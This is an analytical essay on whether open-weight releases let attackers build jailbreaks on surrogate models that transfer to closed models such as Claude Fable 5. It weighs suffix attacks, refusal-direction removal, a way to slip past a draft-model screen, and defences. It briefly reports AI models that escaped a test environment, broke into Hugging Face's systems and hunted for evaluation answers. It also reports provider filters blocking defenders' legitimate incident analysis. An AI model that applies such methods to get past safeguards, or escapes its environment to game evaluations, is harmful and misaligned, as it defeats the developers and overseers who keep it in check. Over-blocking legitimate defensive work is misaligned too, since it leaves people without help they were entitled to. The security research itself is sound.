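Outsiders can also be wrong about which model answered. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had examined a researcher's examples of a supposed Fable 5 jailbreak and concluded that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5. Researchers running a transfer study could make the same mistake if they overlooked the switch to Opus 4.8.

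Some safeguards may act without any visible sign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally described one that would limit the model's help with building advanced AI systems and not tell the user. Within two days, Anthropic revised the document to describe a safeguard that hands such requests to an Opus model.

Developers also change safeguards between tests. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. The red-team study described earlier found a higher success rate on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, but the cause could be the new model, its safeguards or both.

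An attacker cares about the success rate against the whole system. That rate is weak evidence of whether an open and a closed model share weaknesses, which could matter again if the developer offers the same model with fewer filters. Fable 5, for example, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Only the developer can routinely test the model with and without each layer of safeguards.

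### Disclosure and patching

Open weights let outsiders look for flaws without a developer's permission. The clearest case of this helping closed models is still the 2023 suffix attack. Zou and colleagues disclosed it to closed-model developers before publishing, so those companies could examine a weakness that their models shared with Vicuna, an open-weight model.

Researchers can also find flaws without open weights, as Amazon researchers did when they found the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

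Early disclosure gives a developer time to respond before attackers learn the method. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreak severity reflects this. A method that is already public gets the highest score for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

A report helps only if the developer acts on it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still worked months after they had described several ways around Claude's protections, and that Anthropic had not replied to emails. This is one person's account, but it shows why we can't assume a disclosed flaw has been fixed.

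### Turning one attack into training data

After seeing a single attack, defenders can use open models to generate many similar ones and train a filter on them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, they had the open Llama 3.1 70B write 1,000 variations of one successful example. They then trained Llama Guard 2 on the variations and harmless messages to screen incoming messages.

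The researchers used the classifier to protect three models, including the closed GPT-4o. On average, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of kinds it had seen and by 93.6% for altered versions of them. The altered versions are the better test, because an attacker would probably change the method after it stopped working. But the researchers wrote the alterations in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would work against someone who keeps adapting to it.

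This limits what an attacker gains by preparing in private, because the provider still receives the finished attack and may need only one example to block others like it. But the provider has to notice that example first. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could identify jailbreaks after they succeeded, which may be the hardest part in practice.

### Research on how refusal works

Research on the refusal direction, such as the work of Ball and colleagues, depends on open weights. It can help defenders decide what to monitor, but it also helps attackers, because anyone who can find the refusal direction in an open model can remove it from their own copy.

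Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that closed developers frequently adopt safety methods developed on open-weight models, and that closed systems also inform open research. They give no example with this claim, and it is hard to trace who learned what from whom. For instance, Anthropic's probes resemble methods that outside researchers have tested on open models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research on probes. But Anthropic writes in its summary that the technique builds on its own interpretability research.

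Open models also make it easier to find out that a defence doesn't work. One promising method changes a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful answers. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke it within hours of its release. Developers of closed models can learn from such a failure without first relying on the method in their own products.

### Screening prompts with small draft models

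*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses the transfer of jailbreaks between models as a defence. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on a tiny one, a provider can try each incoming prompt on the tiny model first. This combines some advantages of two existing kinds of filter. Filters that check only the prompt are quick but miss many attacks. Filters that also check the large model's answer have more information, but the model must first generate an answer that may then be blocked.

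The system works in three steps:

1. A small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2 labels each draft as safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise it sends the prompt to the large model.

The system also treats refusals by the draft model as a warning sign. Users never see the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter.

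The threshold keeps an occasional unsafe draft from blocking a prompt. If each draft independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe, the system would block the prompt about four times in 100,000. If the chance were 30%, it would block the prompt 89% of the time. Real drafts written for the same prompt probably resemble one another, which may be why the number of drafts made little difference in most of the tests.

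The researchers used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to create 30,000 jailbreak prompts from 50 harmful requests. They built the prompts on three large open models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium. The final system's two draft models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, are hundreds of times smaller than the Llama and Qwen models.

| Comparison, with OPT-125M as the draft model | Result |
|---|---|
| Missed GCG attacks, compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt | 57% fewer |
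| Missed AutoDAN attacks, same comparison | 7.7% fewer |
| Missed attacks on average, compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the large model's answer | 17.4% fewer |
| Time to block an attack, same comparison | 95.4% less |
| Harmless prompts accepted | 98% |

Cai and colleagues' headline figure, a 32.4% reduction in missed attacks, averages very different results for GCG and AutoDAN. It leaves out PAIR, whose prompts are in ordinary language and so are closer to most of the attacks that researchers now transfer to closed models. Results also varied widely in the comparison with the filter that reads answers, with an average of 17.4% and a standard deviation of 44.7 percentage points.

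The defence may not depend on transfer as much as the paper suggests. Meta released OPT-125M in 2022 without safety training, so a jailbreak has no refusals to overcome. The model may write unsafe drafts simply because the prompt mentions something harmful. Testing this would require comparing the jailbreaks with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a question about treating poisoning, but the paper's harmless prompts covered everyday writing, reasoning and general knowledge.

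Accepting 98% of harmless prompts means refusing one in 50, which a provider with millions of users would probably find unacceptable. The latest constitutional classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000, though the two figures come from different sets of prompts.

An attacker who knew about the draft model could look for a prompt that works on the target but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues write this goal as a loss to minimise:

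L = −log p_target(harmful opening) + λ log p_draft(harmful opening)

The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the draft model's answers harmless. The researchers argue that this search would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they didn't test this. The argument applies mainly to searches that use gradients from both models. A search without gradients, which did almost as well as GCG on Llama 2, can score the same text on models with different tokens. For a closed target, the attacker would still need a surrogate or many queries to estimate the first term. A provider could make the task harder by keeping its choice of draft model secret.

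None of the three targets was a closed model. But the draft model doesn't need the target's weights, so OpenAI or Anthropic could put the same screen in front of a closed model.

### Would older open models do?

The benefit of a new release, like its marginal risk, depends on which models are already public. It is what defenders can do with the new model that they can't already do with those models.

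For the defences above, that difference looks small. The draft-model safeguard works with tiny models, and newer ones would not necessarily improve it. GCG attacks transferred to OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M at rates of up to 88%, but much less often to the newer SmolLM2 models. Most of the research on suffixes and refusal also used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, which people can still download.

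The evidence from *Rapid Response* is more mixed. Using a stronger model to write variations had inconsistent effects across the defences, but it substantially improved the best one, retraining the classifier. Generating more variations also helped that defence a great deal, so defenders may be able to make up for a weaker model by using it more.

A near-frontier open model would be more useful for studying weaknesses that small models don't have. For example, researchers can't learn much about how a capable agent handles prompt injections during a long browser task from a small model that can't complete one. Closed developers can study such problems on their own models. Anthropic built its exchange classifiers from Claude models, and OpenAI trained GPT-Red in-house. A strong open release would therefore mainly help outside researchers, and closed models would benefit through what those researchers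 publish or report.

Developers could provide some of that benefit by giving outsiders more access to closed models. Bounty programmes let testers attack the real system, including classifiers that no open model can reproduce. Anthropic has also promised designated US government partners early access to some models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff support for testing.

Such access is limited because the developer chooses who gets it and can change the model before anyone repeats an experiment, which is one reason Meade and colleagues tested open models. Anthropic's list of commitments to the government doesn't mention weights or activations. A developer could let vetted researchers measure activations on its own computers without publishing the weights. Until developers offer that more widely, most outside research on how refusal works inside a model will have to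 use open models.

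## What do supporters and critics of open release make of the risk?

Seger and colleagues warn in a single sentence that a release can expose other developers' models. The sentence ends a passage on how published weights help people work out jailbreaks. Most of the paper's other arguments are about the open model itself and apply only partly to closed models.

One of these arguments is that release has no "undo" function, so a developer can't withdraw an open model that people misuse. Seger and colleagues add that malicious users have a reason to avoid safety updates, so publishing a corrected version doesn't stop anyone from practising on the flawed one. If attackers use an open model as a surrogate for a closed one, the closed model's developer can still change the target, which makes the surrogate a worse guide. But old surrogates seem to lose their value slowly. Vicuna-7B, which dates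 from 2023, helped Lian and colleagues get attacks past GPT-5.

Another objection is that some of the harm from an open release falls on others who had no say in it, which economists call an externality. If an attack transfers to a closed model, that model's developer has to find and fix the weakness. In a prompt injection, the victim may be a user who has never heard of the open model.

Supporters can reply that closed releases create the same kind of risk for other developers. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained only on closed GPT models also had some success against Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI didn't need Google's permission to release those models, just as an open developer wouldn't have. However, OpenAI could have noticed the attacker practicing on its models and stopped it, whereas nobody can stop an attacker from practicing on a downloaded model.

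### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Supporters of open release often argue that it helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Seger and colleagues tested this argument with a framework by the AI governance researchers Shevlane and Dafoe (2020). Its factors are whether attackers and defenders would have had the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, how many extra people would work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how hard those fixes are to spread.

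In ordinary software, attackers could often find the flaws without the source code, a patch usually removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Seger and colleagues expect fixes to work less well for AI models. Researchers often can't locate the cause of a failure inside a model. Its replies are partly random, which makes it hard to rule out every bad one. Models also can't reliably distinguish an injected instruction from ordinary input. Users of an open model may refuse a fix, because safety updates often remove capabilities. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software.

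The last of these problems largely disappears when the target is a closed model, because its developer can change the model or its filters for everyone at once, but finding a good fix is still difficult.

The critics' case is stronger than the paper suggests when we consider who can use the knowledge gained from open weights. OpenAI has white-box access to GPT and can study its weaknesses directly, whereas an outside attacker needs a surrogate, which open weights provide. The closed developer benefits mainly when honest outsiders find a flaw and report it. Whether those reports outweigh the help to attackers depends on how many honest outsiders and attackers are looking for flaws, and on how often developers act on the reports.

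Supporters' argument that attackers learn little from open weights can undercut their argument that open weights help honest researchers. If attackers could find the same flaws in other ways, honest researchers often could too. The two arguments are compatible only if open weights help researchers with work that attackers don't need to do, such as explaining why an attack works. Some research on refusals fits that description.

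### Is a secret model a secure one?

In 1883 the linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key remains secret. Engineers have since turned this into a general warning against "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Applied to AI, the argument is that a closed model was never safe if its safety depends on nobody being able to study a similar one.

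Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July with signatories including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, says open-source software has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". It argues that outsiders can't detect some failures of closed models, and that many teams can find and repair flaws in open ones. The letter doesn't discuss attacks that transfer from open models to closed ones.

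The cipher analogy is weaker than it looks. A cipher's key is short, random and easy to replace, and knowing one person's key reveals nothing about another's. A closed model's key, if it has one, is presumably its weights, since competitors already know the general design. But weights are expensive to replace, and they aren't random, because developers produce them by training on data that overlaps with everyone else's. If an attack developed on one model also works on another, studying the first model's weights has revealed something about the second's.

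Kerckhoffs also assumed that a design could be secure even if everyone knew it. After decades of public attacks, cryptographers have a few ciphers that nobody can break in practice. Public attacks on language models have exposed many weak defences, but no model yet reliably withstands them.

The value of public study depends on how much each fix achieves. If a program has 20 serious flaws and outsiders' reports lead to ten repairs, half the flaws are gone. By contrast, if 20,000 different inputs can break a model and its developer blocks ten of them, 99.95% still work, and attackers have learned where to look for more. AI developers can do better than this if they can block whole groups of attacks at once, as Peng and colleagues' filter did in tests, though broad fixes can also block harmless requests. AI models therefore fall somewhere between the two cases, and better filters move them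 closer to the software case.

Developers of closed models should still follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that attackers have a close surrogate. Anthropic can do this whatever other companies publish. But the principle is about how to design a system, not whether somebody else should supply the surrogate. A bank should build a vault that is safe even if burglars have the plans, but that doesn't make publishing the plans harmless, particularly if the vault is known to be imperfect and the bank can't rebuild it quickly.

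The letter's signatories also warn that depending on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that in a monoculture, where many products rely on one model, they can all fail together, and that customising open models can make products more varied. Such variety would limit the damage from any one jailbreak, but only if the models have different weaknesses. It gives less protection when attacks transfer easily between models. Products built on the same open model may also inherit the same flaws, which Seger and colleagues count as a risk of open release.

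### The marginal-risk framework, applied to transfer

Supporters' other main reply is that attackers don't need open weights. Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a six-step test. They applied it to seven earlier studies of harms such as scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that six of the studies left steps out. They wrote that an incomplete study can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

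The reviewers assessed the paper by Seger and colleagues, one of the seven, only on malware. They found no account of how much harm malware already does, no evidence that open models had added to it, and no adequate statement of the assumptions behind the analysis. They didn't examine the claim that a release exposes other models. Their paper mentions the 2023 suffix experiment elsewhere, in a table of research that open models have made possible.

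Assessing the risk requires a specific threat, including the attacker and their resources. "Attacks on closed models" is too broad, because a person who wants a chatbot's help with a crime faces different defences from someone who hides instructions on a web page to steal an AI agent's data. One specific threat would be someone with moderate technical skill and a few hundred dollars who wants a closed model to help with a cyberattack that no open model could manage.

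The second step is to consider what that person could do without open models. By FAR.AI's estimates, this attacker could afford to find a broad jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one for Claude Fable 5 would cost far more, if one existed at all.

The third step covers existing defences, which here are refusal training, classifiers on messages and answers, and account monitoring. These help explain why the cost differs so much between companies.

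The fourth step, evidence of added risk, is the weakest part of the case for transfer. The comparison by Song and colleagues comes closest to providing that evidence, with a modest advantage over an older direct method on Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for Fable 5, where open weights could make the most difference because direct attacks take so many resources.

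The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Kapoor and colleagues consider sexual images made of people without their consent. Open image models can run on a phone or a laptop, so no company can refuse the request. A transferred jailbreak is easier to defend against because it has to reach the closed developer's servers, where the developer can check the answer whichever model the attacker used to develop the jailbreak.

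The sixth step is to state the assumptions, which in this example are that closed developers keep improving their filters and that closed models stay more capable than open ones at the task. If open models catch up, the attacker will not need to jailbreak a closed one, so the risk from transfer would fall and the risk from misuse of the open model would rise.

Open weights probably give this attacker little extra help against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and how much they help against Fable 5 is unknown. Critics could fairly object that an unknown risk isn't necessarily low. Kapoor and colleagues accept this for most of the harms they studied and conclude that existing research can't measure the added risk well.

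They also name limits of the framework. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, account for the downsides of not releasing, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. It can show where organisations need to cooperate, but it can't make them do so. This last limit is a problem for transfer because the developer releasing the weights would need competitors' help to find out whether its model endangers theirs.

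### What official assessments say about transfer

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, devoted one sentence to attack transfer in *Public Safety*, a chapter of its July 2024 report on open weights. It wrote that people who experiment with open weights may discover new ways to attack closed models, since the two kinds can share features and open models are easier to tamper with.

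A note to that sentence cites Seger and colleagues and gives the example of a jailbreak for Llama 2 that also works on GPT-4 and Claude. This misdescribes the 2023 experiment, whose main transfer test used suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of research models that were easier to break. When Meade and colleagues built suffixes on Llama 2's chat models, the suffixes didn't transfer consistently. The NTIA example therefore suggests that a major company's safety-trained model is a better surrogate than the evidence supports.

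In the same chapter, NTIA assessed two dangers in detail, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Under cyberattacks, it mentioned that people could use open models against other AI systems, for example by generating jailbreak prompts or filling a competitor's training data with synthetic text. These attacks use the open model as a tool, so they don't have to transfer from one model to another. The agency concluded that the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably varied with the method and the attacker's skill, but it didn't estimate the risk from transfer separately. It also cited the 2023 suffix paper as an example of the safety research that open weights allow.

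The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is nearly as brief. After the sentence about similar closed models, Bengio and colleagues add that attackers would have more trouble discovering such flaws using closed models alone, because providers control and monitor their use. They cite only the 2023 suffix paper for this. Their section on open weights lists gaps in the evidence, mainly whether safeguards on open models can withstand deliberate removal, but doesn't include transfer to closed models among them.

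Two official bodies and an influential policy paper thus agree that transfer is possible, but all three rest on the same suffix experiment. NTIA relied on Seger and colleagues, who relied on the experiment, and Bengio and colleagues cited it directly. None of the three passages gives a success rate. Seger and colleagues and NTIA both mention that people can jailbreak models with clever prompts alone, but neither estimates how much a surrogate would add.

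More recent government testing has also focused on the open model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, finished an assessment of the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after its release. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. These comparisons help to estimate how much an attacker would gain from using an open model as a surrogate. If the open model is only a few months behind, an attacker who jailbreaks the newest closed model gains only those few months of progress. The comparisons don't measure how well GLM-5.2 would work as a surrogate.

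### The public debate in 2026

The July letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation. The letter's signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

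Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined to sign. In a post published by Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supports limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He worries that people could use open weights for cyberattacks or biological weapons without any monitoring, but the post doesn't mention attacks on Claude or other closed models.

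Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access favours defenders, arguing that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. This asymmetry doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because a closed developer can sometimes block one within days. An argument that is persuasive about biological weapons may therefore be weak when applied to jailbreak transfer, and vice versa.

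The dispute over distillation may matter more for closed models' security than either side suggested. The letter defends distillation as an ordinary technique and asks for narrow laws against unlawful copying. Amodei wants to stop industrial-scale distillation because it helps Chinese developers catch up. Angell and colleagues found that distillation made one open model a better surrogate for another. If that holds for closed models, limits on distilling Claude could make attacks on Claude harder to prepare, even if developers kept publishing weights.

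The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than their victims. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

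An open model that refuses nothing is an obvious misuse risk, but an attacker can't use it to learn which wording might get past a closed model's refusals, since every wording works on it. It would be more useful for writing attacks. An open model that refuses firmly is harder to misuse as released, but a jailbreak that works on it is better evidence of what might work on Claude. Stronger safety training can thus reduce the risk of misuse while increasing the risk that jailbreaks found on the open model will work on closed ones. People who cite GLM-5.2's lack of refusals as a danger to closed models are confusing these two risks.

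Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open models, complained that closed models' refusals hindered its response to a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems. Staff wanted to use leading closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company advised other defenders to have a model ready that they could run themselves, but said this wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

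Hugging Face didn't yet know which model had attacked it, and considered both a jailbroken closed model and an unrestricted open one. The following week, OpenAI announced that the intruders were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), they had escaped a test environment and were looking for the answers to their evaluations. The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open models. It isn't evidence about transfer, since nobody had used a surrogate to jailbreak the attacking models. But it does show that stricter filters on closed models, the most obvious response to transfer, also block some defenders.

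Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 was by then about as capable at hacking as Mythos and had caused little visible harm in its first month. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, he revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by it, though nervously, and admitted that "fine" understated the expense and disruption for anyone who hadn't expected them.

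This argument is also about misuse, and its method would work badly for transfer. Lambert looked for harm after a release and found less than critics had predicted. If attackers were using GLM-5.3 to prepare jailbreaks for closed models, outsiders would see at most the finished jailbreaks, so little visible harm is weaker evidence against transfer than against hacking. Lambert could at least check the critics' forecast about hacking. The claim that a release "can" expose other models is not a forecast, and a month or even a year with little visible harm could not disprove it.

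### Who gains from each position?

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies selling closed models stand to benefit if governments scrutinize open ones more closely. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Amodei answered that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been the aim. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also approaching a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars.

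The supporters have interests too. Axios reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the letter. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent them out. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, signed the letter. Many of the other signatories are start-ups that build products on open weights and would otherwise have to pay a closed developer.

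OpenAI and Google are harder to classify as supporters or critics, because they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models but also publish open ones. OpenAI signed the letter in July, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was warning about open models with advanced hacking skills.

Companies that sell closed models would be among the main victims if open models seriously weakened their security, and they can test the effect on their own systems. Yet OpenAI and Google signed a letter that doesn't mention this risk, and Amodei left it out of a post about the dangers of open weights. Perhaps they consider it small compared with direct attacks and misuse. But they also have little reason to tell customers that anyone with a downloaded model can learn how to break their products, so their silence is only weak evidence that the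 risk is low.

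## When would transfer justify withholding or delaying a release?

Attackers can already download gpt-oss, Llama, Qwen and many other open-weight models, and nobody can take those copies back. A developer that withholds one more model therefore protects closed models only from whatever the new one would have added. A release makes attacks on a particular closed model more likely to succeed only under these conditions:

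1. The new model is a better surrogate for that target than any open model already available.
2. The attacker can't do as well by querying the target directly.
3. The target's other safeguards, such as filters on its answers, don't stop the attack.

If any of them is missing, transfer to that target isn't a reason to withhold the weights, although misuse of the new model itself might be.

### A worked decision

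Suppose attacks built on existing open models succeed on 20% of harmful requests to a closed model, attacks built on the new model would succeed on 35%, and direct attacks succeed on 50%. If attackers always use the best method they have, what the release adds depends on who is attacking:

| Attacker | Best rate without the release | Best rate with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can query the closed model freely | 50% (direct attack) | 50% (direct attack) | 0 points |
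| Can send only finished attacks | 20% (existing surrogates) | 35% (new model) | 15 points |

The same release is harmless in the first row but helps the attacker considerably in the second. Someone who can easily replace a banned account belongs in the first row, while someone who wants help with a weapon and fears that the provider will report them is closer to the second.

The zero in the first row holds only if attackers use a single method. Direct attacks fail on half the requests, and attacks transferred from the new model might succeed on a few of those. If, out of every 100 requests, transferred attacks succeeded on five that no other method could crack, the success rate of an attacker who tried every method would rise by five percentage points. An assessment should therefore record which requests each method succeeds on, as well as the totals.

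Filtering the closed model's answers reduces how much the release helps an attacker. If the rates above describe the model without its filter, and the filter blocks 80% of harmful answers regardless of the attack used, the second attacker's success rate rises from 4% to 7%. The release then adds three percentage points instead of 15.

The better closed developers become at stopping direct attacks, the more other companies' releases matter to their security. Suppose a closed developer's account monitoring gets better at spotting repeated attempts, and the success rate of direct attacks falls from 50% to 10%. The first attacker now does best with a surrogate too, so the release adds 15 percentage points to its success rate instead of nothing. The closed model is still safer than before, because the attacker's best success rate is at most 35%, down from 50%.

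The extra risk from a release lasts only until somebody else publishes an equally good surrogate. If a competitor will do that in three months, withholding the model forever prevents only three months of added risk. Whether 15 points justifies a delay depends on what the requests were for. It could justify a long one if they were for help with a biological weapon, but not if they were for insulting jokes.

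### What OpenAI measured before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI published its worst-case study of gpt-oss alongside the model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with at least $1 million worth of computing power who could train the model further but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero. Then they trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges.

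The study did not test whether attacks built on gpt-oss work on OpenAI's hosted models. It used OpenAI's closed model o3 only for comparison. The main biology tests used a version of o3 that complies with unsafe requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. This assumes that o3's refusals have already been bypassed, so the comparison can't show whether gpt-oss makes bypassing them easier. If jailbreaks of o3 often fail, the comparison also understates what gpt-oss adds to attackers' options. The study's comparison with other open models avoids that understatement.

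OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) doesn't report a transfer test either, though it describes similarities to OpenAI's closed models that are reasons to run one. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to reason with techniques similar to those it used for o3, and wrote that this gave the models a personality similar to ChatGPT's. It also extended the tokenizer from GPT-4o and o4-mini for gpt-oss, so all of these models would split an adversarial suffix into much the same tokens.

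The card does include jailbreak tests, in which OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, replied safely to between 97.9% and 99.3% of them, depending on the category, and the closed o4-mini did about as well. But two models can have the same score and fail on different requests, and testing known jailbreaks can't show which new ones attackers will find once they have the weights. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues later got gpt-oss-120b to comply with 90% of their requests, using up to 100 attempts on each.

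Outside reviewers had little opportunity to raise the matter. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI's guidelines limited the recommendations to catastrophic risks and to changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days, mainly better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities and additional evaluations. METR wrote that it had not evaluated the merits of releasing the weights. One recommendation in the model card was fairly close to the subject. It concerned how well open models could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals. OpenAI declined it because closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in its tests.

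Nearly three months after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that resemble part of a closed model's defences. They read a written policy and judge whether messages comply with it. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI says it uses the same approach internally. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that the release would make it easier to find ways around "the classifiers and other similar safeguards". Krueger didn't cite a test, and it remains unknown how well attacks on these models carry over to OpenAI's private filters.

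For this release, OpenAI relied on the earlier worst-case study, reasoning that the new models were versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned without additional biological or cybersecurity data. That argument is sound for misuse of the models for weapons or hacking, but it doesn't cover the danger Krueger described. An attacker could use a classifier to practice getting past other classifiers even if the one used for practice had no biological knowledge.

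### What other frameworks and the law require

Other methods for assessing open models share this focus. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from FAR.AI, measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 unsolved problems under five headings: training data, resistance to tampering, tests of tampering, staged deployment and tracking models after release. No heading is devoted to attacks on other developers' models.

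Most large AI companies have safety policies that require extra precautions when a model reaches a set level of capability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that nearly all the published policies set these thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could stay below every threshold and still be the best available surrogate for Claude.

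Zhang's main complaint is that assessments rarely specify the type of attacker. Zhang proposes describing attackers in advance by six attributes, including technical skill, money, infrastructure and how long they are prepared to work. For transfer, this would determine which row of the table above applies. An attacker's infrastructure, for instance, might include a supply of fresh accounts.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have had legal duties concerning "systemic risk" since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting them. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. One safeguard it suggests is holding back the weights at first.

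ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the risks the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A transferred jailbreak could contribute to most of these, so a careful developer might well consider transfer. But the code's measures on identifying and analysing risks don't mention testing for it.

Under the code, a signatory must review its safety framework if, for example, it has good reason to believe that its safeguards have become much less effective. A closed developer may therefore have to carry out a review when a competitor's release weakens its safeguards, but the competitor has no equally clear duty to warn it. The code's introduction mentions cooperating with "stakeholders likely to be affected by the model", which could include other developers, but an introductory principle is weaker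 than a commitment.

These duties would also miss many surrogates. The experts who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to be subject to them, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The law presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, far more than developers usually use for a model with eight billion weights. Song and colleagues needed only a model of that size to train their attacker against Claude.

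### A transfer test before release

A developer could test for transfer before release with existing methods. It would build attacks on the new model and on the best existing open models, using the same requests and search budget for each. Then it would send all the attacks, including those that failed on the model they were built on, to several closed models from different companies. Comparing the new model's results with those of the existing open models would test the first condition. Attacking the same closed models directly, with a limited number of queries, would test the second.

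Testers should also send each closed model the plain requests, as many times as they send the attacks, because it may answer some of them without an attack. The judge should be independent of the surrogates, unlike the one Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

The test needs more requests to detect smaller differences. The developer would need about 140 requests for each surrogate to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% at the usual significance level, and about 1,100 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%.

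Repeated runs also matter because two searches on the same surrogate can produce attacks of very different quality. Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs. With one run on each surrogate, the gap between two surrogates has a standard error of about 14 points, so a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. With five runs on each, the standard error falls to about six points.

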